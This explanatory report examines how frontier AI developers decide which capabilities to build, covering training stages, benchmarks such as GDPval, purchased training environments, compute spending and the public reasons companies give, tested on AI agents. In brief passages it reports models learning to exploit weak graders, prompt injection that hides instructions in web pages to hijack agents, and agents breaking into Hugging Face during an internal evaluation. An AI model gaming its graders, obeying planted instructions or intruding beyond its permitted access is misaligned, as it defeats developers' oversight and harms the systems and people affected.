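# How AI developers decide which new capabilities are worth building

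## What is being decided, and the three tests a capability can face

A capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as writing software, translating a contract or changing a person's mind about a tax. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, aim for some capabilities on purpose and get others as a side effect of training. In both cases, people at the company decide whether to pay for the work, whether staff may use the result and whether to sell it. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) observe that research on responsible AI mostly looks at systems already in use and seldom at the earlier choice to build them. They call a decision not to build a proposed system "non-development" and a decision to stop building or using a system "abandonment".

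### How a general model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general models, describes the stages in which developers build one. They first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text, images or audio through the model, which gradually picks up the patterns in it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular purpose. Post-training then adapts it for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples from a field they care about. In reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks, reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't. The reward can come from people's judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

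After that, engineers join the model to other software, such as a chat window, a content filter or web access. An AI agent is one such combination, in which a model with tools such as a browser and a memory pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. The company then deploys the system to its own staff or to customers, and keeps updating it.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they answer, and less from making them larger. This shift gives developers more control over particular capabilities, because they choose tasks individually in post-training.

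Few developers publish what they chose at each stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, is an exception. The team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Because this stage uses most of the computing power, the team settled the main decisions beforehand through small experiments, and chose the mix of data by predicting how a full-sized model would score on benchmarks (standard tests). It then shifted the data towards what the finished model was meant to do: handle long documents, reason, write code, follow instructions and work as an agent. For reinforcement learning, it chose five domains: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while holding back when unsure. It trained a separate copy of the model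 in each domain, merged the copies, looked for remaining gaps and closed them with more fine-tuning. In the team's account, the safety check comes at the end, alongside work to make the model cheaper to run.

### Where someone can say no

A person with authority can stop a capability at four points. The first is the choice of research direction, which covers the problems a team works on, the training tasks it builds and the benchmarks it tries to improve on. Stopping a capability here costs little and usually leaves no public trace. The second is the large training run, which commits most of the money. A team that changes its mind about the data halfway through has to pay for much of the run again, so the decision is really made during the weeks of small experiments beforehand.

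Internal deployment is easy to overlook because customers don't see it. Staff start using the new model, perhaps to write code for the next one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know especially little about these internal systems. Public release is the last and most visible point. A company can withdraw an online service, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. By the time of release, the company has also paid for the capability and may rely on it, so rejecting it is much harder than it would have been earlier.

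### Capability targets and by-products

A capability target is a capability that a developer deliberately trains for or plans to reach. A by-product capability appears through general training without anyone aiming for it. *K2-Horizon* describes examples of both. The team trained copies of a model for particular kinds of work and then merged them. The score of the copy trained for knowledge work rose from 45 to 59 per cent on a benchmark of professional tasks, as intended. The merged model also improved from 37.8 to 46.1 on a benchmark of command-line work, which no copy had been trained for. Earlier stages had included plenty of code, however, so this improvement was a by-product of the reinforcement learning but hardly of the project as a whole.

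*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment by Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. The researchers trained an open model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose by 5.8 points. After training, the model kept track of the wider goal better during small steps and checked its results more, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The researchers hypothesize that long tasks in any field train the same habit of keeping to the goal, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, a company that trains a model for office work may also improve its programming without intending to.

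Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer aimed for a capability or got it as a by-product of other training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that one of the company's models turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while an earlier model did so only twice in several hundred attempts. They write that they did not explicitly train for this and that it followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an openly speculative essay written without inside information, argues that direct reinforcement learning on attacks seems more likely, because the gains are so concentrated in cybersecurity and a computer can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic's account deserves more weight because its staff know what they trained,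 but outsiders cannot confirm it from the published scores.

One capability can also arise both as a by-product and as a deliberate target. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss politics with 19 language models, and compared their change of opinion with that of a control group. Among models given the same ordinary chat training, persuasion grew as a by-product of scale, by about 1.8 percentage points with each tenfold increase. The researchers then targeted persuasion directly by training a second model to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would change the listener's mind most, and using that reply at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a far larger commercial model. The methods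 that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Developers cannot list every by-product in advance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models of the same size that differ only in their random starting values. On many tasks, some of these models succeed reliably and others fail completely, though larger models are more likely to succeed.

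### What developers still choose

All this makes "should we build this?" an awkward question to ask about a general model, whose makers do not build its abilities one by one. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that large-scale pre-training gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that post-training merely brings them out in usable form. The K2 team's measurements partly support this. Reinforcement learning on knowledge work raised the model's success rate at the first attempt from 73 to 89 per cent, but raised its chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts only from 91 to 98 per cent. Most of the gain came from the model doing reliably what it could already do sometimes.

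Yet Rathi and Radford also showed that a developer can choose to suppress a by-product capability. To make models that knew little medicine but were otherwise normal, they used a classifier to find medical words and phrases in the training data and kept the models from learning from them. Their largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. On medical text, they did no better than an unfiltered model trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, although the largest had 1.8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), a small fraction of what frontier models have. Medicine was a stand-in for dangerous skills, which models this small are too weak to show. It may also be an easy case, because medical text is fairly simple to recognise.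 Removing a model's skill at attacking software while keeping its skill at repairing it could be much harder, since Carlini and colleagues attribute both skills in their model to the same improvements.

Filtering also has a practical drawback, since a developer who wants several versions of a model with different abilities has to pay for several training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents a method that produces those versions from a single run and comes close to the results of filtering. A company could use such a method to give a capability to some users and withhold it from the rest.

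Developers also choose which tools and permissions to give a model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their example, the model, tools and request stay the same while the division of work between user and agent changes. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. Two levels up, the agent does the planning and consults the user as it goes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same distinction in a scheme for organisations, where an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not determine how much autonomy it gets. Whether an agent acts alone for days therefore depends partly on the model's ability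 and partly on what its developers allow.

### The three tests

A company with a real choice about a capability can put it to three tests, and it is easy to run them together.

A capability passes the safety test if its risks are low enough to accept. Reviewers need an estimate of the harm that remains after safeguards and a limit to compare it with. One way to set that limit is to use the danger thresholds in companies' policies, which are levels of capability that trigger safeguards or a halt. Benefits don't count in this test, so a useless feature passes if it is harmless enough.

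A capability passes the net-benefit test if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, compared with not having the capability at all. A capability that poses a serious risk can pass if the gain is larger, while one that poses a slight risk can fail if nobody gains anything. The result depends heavily on whose gains and losses are counted, since the people who benefit from a capability are often not the people it hurts.

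A capability passes the need test if it serves an important purpose that less risky means cannot serve. Whoever applies the test has to name that purpose and examine the other ways of achieving it, including those that don't use AI. A capability can do more good than harm and still fail if something safer would do most of the good. Passing doesn't make a capability safe, because its risks may be too high to accept even if people badly need it.

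In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) include a need test in a toolkit for companies covered by the European Union's AI law. Before a team defines the intended use of its system, it must show that the system would be more effective and more desirable than the alternatives. It sets out the problem, explains what AI contributes, records how well existing technical and non-technical practices perform, and answers the criticisms and past failures of similar systems. The toolkit also gives examples of companies that chose not to go ahead with a project, including a recommendation engine for a gambling product. The Act itself prohibits some practices outright, so Hollanek and colleagues slightly exaggerate in saying it takes for granted that companies will build AI systems. But for the high-risk systems it permits, the Act regulates matters such as data,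 accuracy and monitoring, and does not require a company to show that anyone needs the system. Some rules on radiation and medicines have gone further. The toolkit is voluntary, and it suits products with a single purpose better than general models, whose makers have no single problem to define.

### One feature put to all three

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to offer all its customers a feature that can say any sentence in anyone's voice, given a short recording of that person speaking.

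Reviewers who apply the safety test think first of fraud, such as a caller who sounds like a relative in trouble. Engineers add safeguards so that the system blocks imitations of well-known politicians, hides an identifying mark in every recording and logs who made it. If the reviewers then judge that the remaining risk falls below the company's limit, the feature passes.

For the net-benefit test, they also count what people gain. Studios could dub actors in their own voices, people who are losing their speech could keep the sound of it, and many customers would enjoy using the capability. The harms are the frauds that get past the safeguards and everyone having a little less reason to trust a familiar voice on the phone. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about which is greater. For this example, we will assume the benefits narrowly outweigh the harms.

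The result of the need test depends on the purpose, and the company's strongest one is helping patients who are about to lose the power of speech. These patients can usually spend an hour recording and give consent in the same session. A version that required a long recording and live consent would serve nearly all of them and be of little use to a fraudster, so the any-voice version fails the need test. People who have already lost their voice and have only an old clip of it need a tool that can work from that clip, so a version that only clinics can use might pass. But if the company released the clinic version for download, it could meet the need and still fail on safety, because anyone might remove the restrictions.

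How the company words the purpose can decide the test's result. If the purpose is "imitating any voice from a short recording", no alternative can serve it, so the test cannot rule the capability out. If the purpose is "letting patients speak", a standard synthetic voice would be enough, but many patients would rightly object that they had asked for their own voice.

Now suppose nobody planned the feature, and a general speech model turned out to have the ability after training. The company can no longer refuse at the research stage, but it still decides whether to switch the ability on, for whom and with what checks, and whether to filter the training data for its next model.

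A company that ran only the safety test would sell the original feature to everyone, while one that ran the need test before starting work might have built only the clinic version. So it matters which tests developers actually apply, when they apply them, and how much the tests affect what they build.

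## How a capability becomes a development target

Frontier developers plan mostly in private, so outsiders have to reconstruct their choices from roadmaps, benchmarks, financial filings and the accounts of people who sell training tasks to developers. This evidence suggests that a company typically sets a broad goal, then its researchers find a way to measure progress, someone builds tasks for the model to practise on, and managers give the project computing power. Customers and rivals influence every step.

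### Missions and roadmaps

OpenAI's stated mission is to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) good for everyone. The company defines AGI as a system that works autonomously and "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). By that definition, a system that greatly helped people with things nobody pays for would bring the company no closer to its goal.

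In July 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI had defined five levels of progress toward AGI. *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (Axios, 2024) lists them as chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which take actions; innovators, which help with inventions; and organisations, which do the work of an organisation. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, OpenAI showed the levels to its staff and planned to show them to investors later. OpenAI placed itself at the first level, close to the second, and expected third-level agents to act for a user for several days.

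Reasoning models and agents are now ordinary products, so the list is mainly of historical interest. It ranks systems by how much they can do, and no level includes a problem for the system to solve. As in the voice example, no capability can fail the need test when its purpose is worded this way. OpenAI's later goal of an automated AI researcher is worded the same way. Still, we can't tell from one-line definitions of the levels which projects the company paid for.

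Anthropic's legal purpose is even broader. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's lasting good. Anthropic must balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct affects. The wording presupposes that advanced AI will be developed and could cover almost any capability.

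*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, identifies the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. It also reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Anthropic's mission permits this target, but the company chose it because of competition.

### Benchmarks

A roadmap is too vague to guide daily research. Researchers need a score to judge whether an experiment worked, and benchmarks supply one. The K2 Team, for example, chose its training data by predicting benchmark scores. So the people who choose what goes into a benchmark also influence what models become good at.

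*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built a benchmark of economically valuable work. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP, including manufacturing, finance, health care and government. In each sector, it selected about five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages across all workers. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if a language model classified at least 60 per cent of its tasks as digital, weighted by importance and similar ratings. The tasks came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

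Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report, a set of slides or a design drawing. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. To grade a model, other professionals in the same occupation compare its product with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one. In 2025, the best model won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, but that figure is now out of date.

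The nine sectors do not include farming or construction, and the selection also leaves out physical work and unpaid work such as looking after a parent. Within the chosen occupations, the researchers excluded tasks that depend on extensive unwritten know-how, access to personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Each request also includes all the background, whereas in a real job finding out what to do can be much of the work. When the researchers cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse.

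A task gets into GDPval because employers spend a lot on the people who do that kind of work. Nobody had to show that those workers wanted help or that simpler software would not be enough. A benchmark built from the problems people bring to legal aid offices would also measure legal work, but a developer trying to score well on it would be aiming to help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

Patwardhan and colleagues present GDPval as a way to anticipate economic effects, and they don't describe it as a training target. But they also report that GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when a longer prompt made it check its formatting, and they suggest training could bring further gains. A team that already tracks a score and knows how to raise it needs little else to adopt it as a target.

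The win rate is also a poor measure of harm, because graders only say which product is better. When other experts re-examined the cases that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3 per cent of its products in those cases as catastrophic, which includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. A net-benefit test based on GDPval would have to count these catastrophic failures separately.

### Training tasks

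Once researchers can measure a capability, they need something for the model to practise on. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks in a simulated workplace, called an environment. For example, the environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and one task might be to make a table of revenue by region. A grader, usually another program, compares the result with a reference solution.

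Developers buy many of these tasks. Palazzolo reports in *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* that developers pay start-ups to copy popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel, and that investors valued one such start-up, Fleet, at $750 million. Barber and Denain draw on interviews with 18 people at such start-ups, smaller AI companies and frontier developers in an article for the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

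The orders partly show what developers want. Mathematics and programming came first, because a computer can check the answers. Office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, are now a major area of growth. One start-up founder said this is because labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The founder sells environments and has an interest in predicting growth, but suppliers do see what developers order, even if they don't hear all the reasons.

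Requiring capabilities to be quantifiable seriously limits what developers can target. Even in programming, one researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions may pass the same automatic tests though some are better engineered than others. A developer can pay people to judge quality or have another model apply a written marking scheme, but models learn to exploit weak graders. Interviewees ranked preventing this among their main concerns. Developers can therefore pass over a useful capability for a less useful one that is easier to score.

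The model must also already be able to do the task occasionally. If every attempt fails, training has no successful behaviour to reinforce, and if every attempt succeeds, there is nothing left to learn. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Developers can work towards a distant capability through easier tasks, but the method still favours tasks that models can almost do, whether or not those are what people need most.

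These choices can determine much of what a model becomes good at. According to the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used the same base model for its flagship models over 18 months, and all their gains in that time came from post-training and from more computing power for reinforcement learning. Outsiders may be able to see fewer of the training tasks now. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were building substantially more of them in-house. This lets developers avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep their training priorities confidential.

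### Customers and rivals

Developers learn which capabilities customers want from sales, usage records and partnerships. Barber and Denain describe Anthropic working with Benchling, which makes laboratory software, on biology tasks, and OpenAI working with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They also mention that companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn their users' data into training tasks. These sources reflect what current customers and partners want, and leave out people who might benefit more but don't use the product or can't pay for it.

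A rival's release can turn an idea into a target by proving that it works and making it cheaper for others to build. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, explain that companies at the frontier have to test many plausible research directions. Companies behind them can sometimes proceed just from knowing that something is possible. They can also read publications, hear rumours, study a released model's behaviour or train on its answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models for training.

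Rivals also affect timing. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than the earlier GPT-4.5 partly because market pressure left it little time for a longer effort. This explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference about OpenAI's reasons.

### Computing power

Every project then competes for computing power, or compute. Denain and Wu show that most research compute goes on work other than training the finished models. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and that only 9.6 per cent of it went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the company never released. At MiniMax, final runs took 22.6 per cent of $141 million, and at Z.ai, another Chinese company, they took 12.3 per cent of $216 million. These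 shares have wide margins of error, but final runs were clearly a minority of the spending at all three companies.

If a rule for reviewing capabilities early had applied only to final training runs, it would have covered about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

The scale of spending on compute gives AI companies a strong reason to prefer capabilities that customers will pay for. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research compute at about $9 billion for 2025, and Barber and Denain give a projection of around $19 billion for 2026, nearly four times the 2024 figure. Total compute spending is larger because it includes serving customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion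 in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's much larger plans.

None of these figures breaks down spending by capability. An outsider can estimate how much OpenAI spends on research, but not how much of that goes towards better programming, longer independent work or more persuasive conversation. As Denain and Wu note, companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute, and the data Denain and Wu use on the two Chinese companies became available only because both sold shares to the public.

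### The reasons researchers publish

Research papers are easier to examine than company plans. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line, recorded the qualities it praised, and graded how well it connected its project to a social need and whether it discussed possible harm.

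The final version of their study, published in 2022, found that 68 per cent of the papers mentioned no societal need. Another 17 per cent named one without justifying the connection, 11 per cent justified it somewhat and 4 per cent did so rigorously. Only two papers mentioned that the work might have negative effects. By contrast, 96 per cent appealed to performance and 84 per cent to efficiency. The typical influential paper argued that its method worked better than the previous one but did not explain why this was worth doing.

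Pairs of readers agreed substantially on the grades for need and harm, so the counts are fairly reliable for these papers. They are weaker evidence about developers. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 per cent over the decade, so industry was certainly part of this culture. But researchers write conference papers to convince reviewers in a few pages, and may leave out a purpose that their colleagues take for granted. A company's internal proposal could contain a detailed business case, or even an assessment of need, that the paper omits. The sample also ends in 2019, before today's general models became products.

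Later studies have extended this work without repeating its central count. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as the earlier papers had. But Jiang and colleagues did not grade how well a paper justified its purpose, and Birhane and colleagues had found that automatic methods miss values expressed indirectly.

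In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) looked at medical imaging and found detailed justifications both for using large general models and for abstaining from them. So at least some researchers argue in print about whether to use a technology at all.

### What workers want and what start-ups build

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, used the same O\*NET database as GDPval but began with workers' preferences instead of wages. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about computer-based tasks in their jobs. Workers first considered how much they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do the task for them completely. A group of 52 AI experts judged how far existing systems could do so. The results cover 844 tasks.

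Workers' average rating of how much they wanted automation was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of the tasks. Their most common reason for wanting it was to free up time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, workers were positive about automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks, and several said they did not want AI to create content for them. Across all occupations, workers' wishes correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' ratings of feasibility, so knowing that a task can be automated is little help in predicting whether workers want it automated.

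The researchers then had a language model match companies backed by Y Combinator, a large investor in start-ups, to the tasks their products might perform. They found that 41.0 per cent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate, which they call a critical mismatch. Their data support the milder conclusion that the start-ups seem indifferent to workers' wishes. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the tasks workers wanted automated and the others. And if "little wish" means a rating no higher than the midpoint, more than half of all tasks qualify, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would have done no better. The companies cluster in software development and business analysis.

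Usage records would not have corrected this. In an earlier sample, the ten occupations whose members most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of Anthropic's chatbot, though this may be partly because some of them employ few people.

The survey is an imperfect guide to what developers should build. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, and their ratings apply to the systems of early 2025, which newer agents have surpassed. Some workers may not have known what AI could do, or may have held back for fear of losing their jobs. Workers may also want AI for tasks that don't need it. For example, a nurse may want to hand over a conversation that the patient would rather have with a nurse, and an ordinary script may be enough for a dull spreadsheet task.

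Start-ups are also an imperfect stand-in for frontier developers. Many of them build products on models that others have trained, so they choose an application after someone else has chosen the capability. A frontier developer could directly compare the tasks it buys and builds for training with what workers say they want. Outsiders can't, because they don't have the list of tasks.

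## The reasons developers give, tested on autonomous agents

Frontier developers publish reasons for building more capable systems, but not their lists of training tasks. Five arguments recur: the benefits are large, others will build these systems anyway, safety research needs the strongest models, society adapts better to gradual release, and defenders need the capabilities attackers will have. Most of these arguments appear in two 2023 essays, one by Anthropic and one by OpenAI.

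AI agents are a good test of these arguments because developers had a choice about whether to build them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) still treated it as an open question whether future systems would "act independently or merely generate information for humans". By 2026, several companies were selling systems that act independently.

### The benefits are large

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said AGI could increase abundance, speed up the economy and help scientists make discoveries. It also expected a serious risk of misuse, accidents and social disruption. It concluded that stopping development forever is neither possible nor desirable because the upside is so great, and that developers and society must work out how to do it well. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, makes a similar case for OpenAI's current products, which she says let people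 pursue ideas they previously lacked the time, money or expertise for.

The argument has two premises, that advanced AI will do a great deal of good and that developers can keep the harm smaller than the good. If both are true, AI passes the net-benefit test. Trials comparing people with and without access to a capability would provide evidence about the benefits, and incident records would do the same for the harms. But the argument doesn't address the need test, because it doesn't compare AI with safer ways of getting the same benefits.

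The argument is also too broad, because the benefits OpenAI lists are those of AI as a whole, while a company decides about particular capabilities. A model can help chemists find a drug without being able to shop, so the value of the drug cannot justify building the ability to shop. A company can accept an argument against stopping "forever" and still delay a capability or leave it out.

### Others will build it anyway

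Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the future it expected. It has since called its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes that passage to mock it, asking how work for the US Defense Department counts as safety. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Martin finds a "collective fatalism" across the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent any technology that is possible.

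The argument that a company should build a capability because its rivals will build it anyway holds only if the capability would arrive about as soon without the company, and the company would handle it better than its rivals would. This is a net-benefit argument with an unusual baseline, a world in which a rival has the capability. The company therefore counts only its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what others would do anyway. Good evidence would show how close the rivals are and what they do when one company holds back.

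In notes on Anthropic's essay, Matuschak objects that the company discusses neither its own strong incentives to speed up nor its effect on other companies. The second omission is more damaging, because a careful company that builds a capability first may lead its rivals to follow by showing them what is possible. "Sooner or later" is also a weaker claim than "soon", and a few years' delay could be worth a lot.

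If every company reasons this way, their shared belief that the technology is inevitable helps make it so. Martin compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will too. In September 2026, the heads of both companies called for a slowdown, which suggests they think the pace can be controlled. Even if the companies are right that the technology is inevitable, that doesn't show that anyone needs it.

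### Safety research needs the strongest models

Anthropic says the need to do safety research on large models is a major reason it exists. It argues that some serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers must see how those methods change as models grow. It also argues that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need convincing evidence of the danger, and can probably get it only by studying large models.

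This argument comes closest of the five to meeting the need test, because it includes both a purpose and a reason why smaller, less risky models won't serve it. The evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford's small models were too weak to have dangerous skills, which supports Anthropic's argument, but the researchers still learned something useful about filtering from them.

Developers need access to a strong model to do research, but they don't need to sell it. Anthropic, for example, trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. A company that wants to sell its research model needs a further argument, perhaps that the sales will pay for the next round of research.

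Anthropic admitted that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a critic's allegation that this happened. The critic says that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier. Outsiders can't easily check what the leaders said in private, but they can see that the company moved to the frontier.

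The essay also describes a case where the argument would no longer justify building. In Anthropic's "pessimistic scenario", nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, so developers must not build very advanced AI. The company said it should act as though this might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Since Anthropic also sells the models, it has a financial interest in what that evidence shows.

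OpenAI has widened the argument over time. In 2023, it wrote that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. *AI progress and recommendations* said that empirical safety research could help the world decide whether the field should slow down. More recently, *Built for broad benefit* said that OpenAI would need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. On this view, researchers need strong models to help with safety research as well as to study. Testing whether they need that help would require finding out how far human researchers could get with weaker tools.

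### Society adapts better to gradual release

OpenAI's 2023 essay recommends releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems, so that there is more than one chance to get things right. People can then try the technology, governments can write rules and developers can correct mistakes while the stakes are low. Astral Codex Ten's discussion of the essay adds that preparing is easier with concrete systems to think about.

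The argument bears on the safety test mainly for later systems, because each release is supposed to make the next one safer. A good record would list faults that users found in a weaker system and that the company fixed before releasing a stronger one. It would also show enough time between releases for people outside the company to respond, since a rapid series of small steps gives society little more chance to adapt than one large step.

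Release also reveals only the problems that customers run into. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal evaluation. OpenAI said in 2023 that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

People disagree even about an early test of gradual release, OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company now considers this excessive caution, a result of expecting AGI to arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replies that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already the gradual approach. If Brundage is right, gradual release can be a reason to withhold a model for a while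 as well as a reason to release it.

### Defenders need what attackers will have

*The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 post from OpenAI, argues that attackers will eventually have AI that finds flaws in software. By this reasoning, a responsible company should build the capability and give it to defenders first, so that they can repair the flaws in time.

Because the purpose is specific, a company could properly test whether this capability is needed by asking whether existing security tools, human experts or a weaker model could find the same flaws. It would also have to count the flaws that defenders repaired, since finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the update. If attackers would otherwise have gone years without the capability, building it may create the danger the company wants to prevent.

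The argument justifies, at most, giving the capability to defenders. OpenAI followed that logic with GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company judged that the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

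### What companies said when they launched agents

In 2024, Anthropic gave a Claude model the ability to operate a computer. The model looks at screenshots, works out how far to move the cursor, then clicks and types. The company explained in *Developing a computer use model* that a vast amount of work happens on computers and that a model able to use ordinary software would have many new applications.

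Anthropic also explained why it was releasing computer use so early. The ability mostly let the model apply skills it already had, and the model still needed only the company's existing safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2. Later models might pose catastrophic risks, which computer use could make worse. Anthropic therefore judged it safer to start addressing the problems now than to introduce the ability in a much more dangerous model. One such problem was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to hijack the agent.

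This is a strong version of the argument for gradual release, because it compares two dates for introducing the same capability and gives a reason to prefer the earlier one. But it assumes that Anthropic would add computer use at some point, and the company did not explain why its later, riskier models should have the ability at all.

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. *Introducing Operator* (2025) promised to save people time on repetitive tasks such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. Businesses could hope for more engagement and a larger share of visitors who buy. OpenAI was also working with the City of Stockton to make it easier to enrol in public services. OpenAI offered Operator first to Pro subscribers in the United States, to learn from a small group.

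In *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a companion post about the underlying model, OpenAI came close to arguing that the agent was needed. It said that an agent that could use any screen could handle the many uncommon tasks that had no special software connection. This does compare the agent with an alternative, but only by how many tasks each can do, not by how risky each is. A shorter form might have helped Stockton's residents as much as an agent.

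Operator was also unreliable. In OpenAI's trials, it made a shopping list correctly ten times out of ten but succeeded in only three of ten searches for a townhouse. OpenAI trained it to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and to refuse banking transactions.

In July 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes a sample request to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it would treat the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but turned on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*, notes that companies were competing increasingly hard to build such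 agents.

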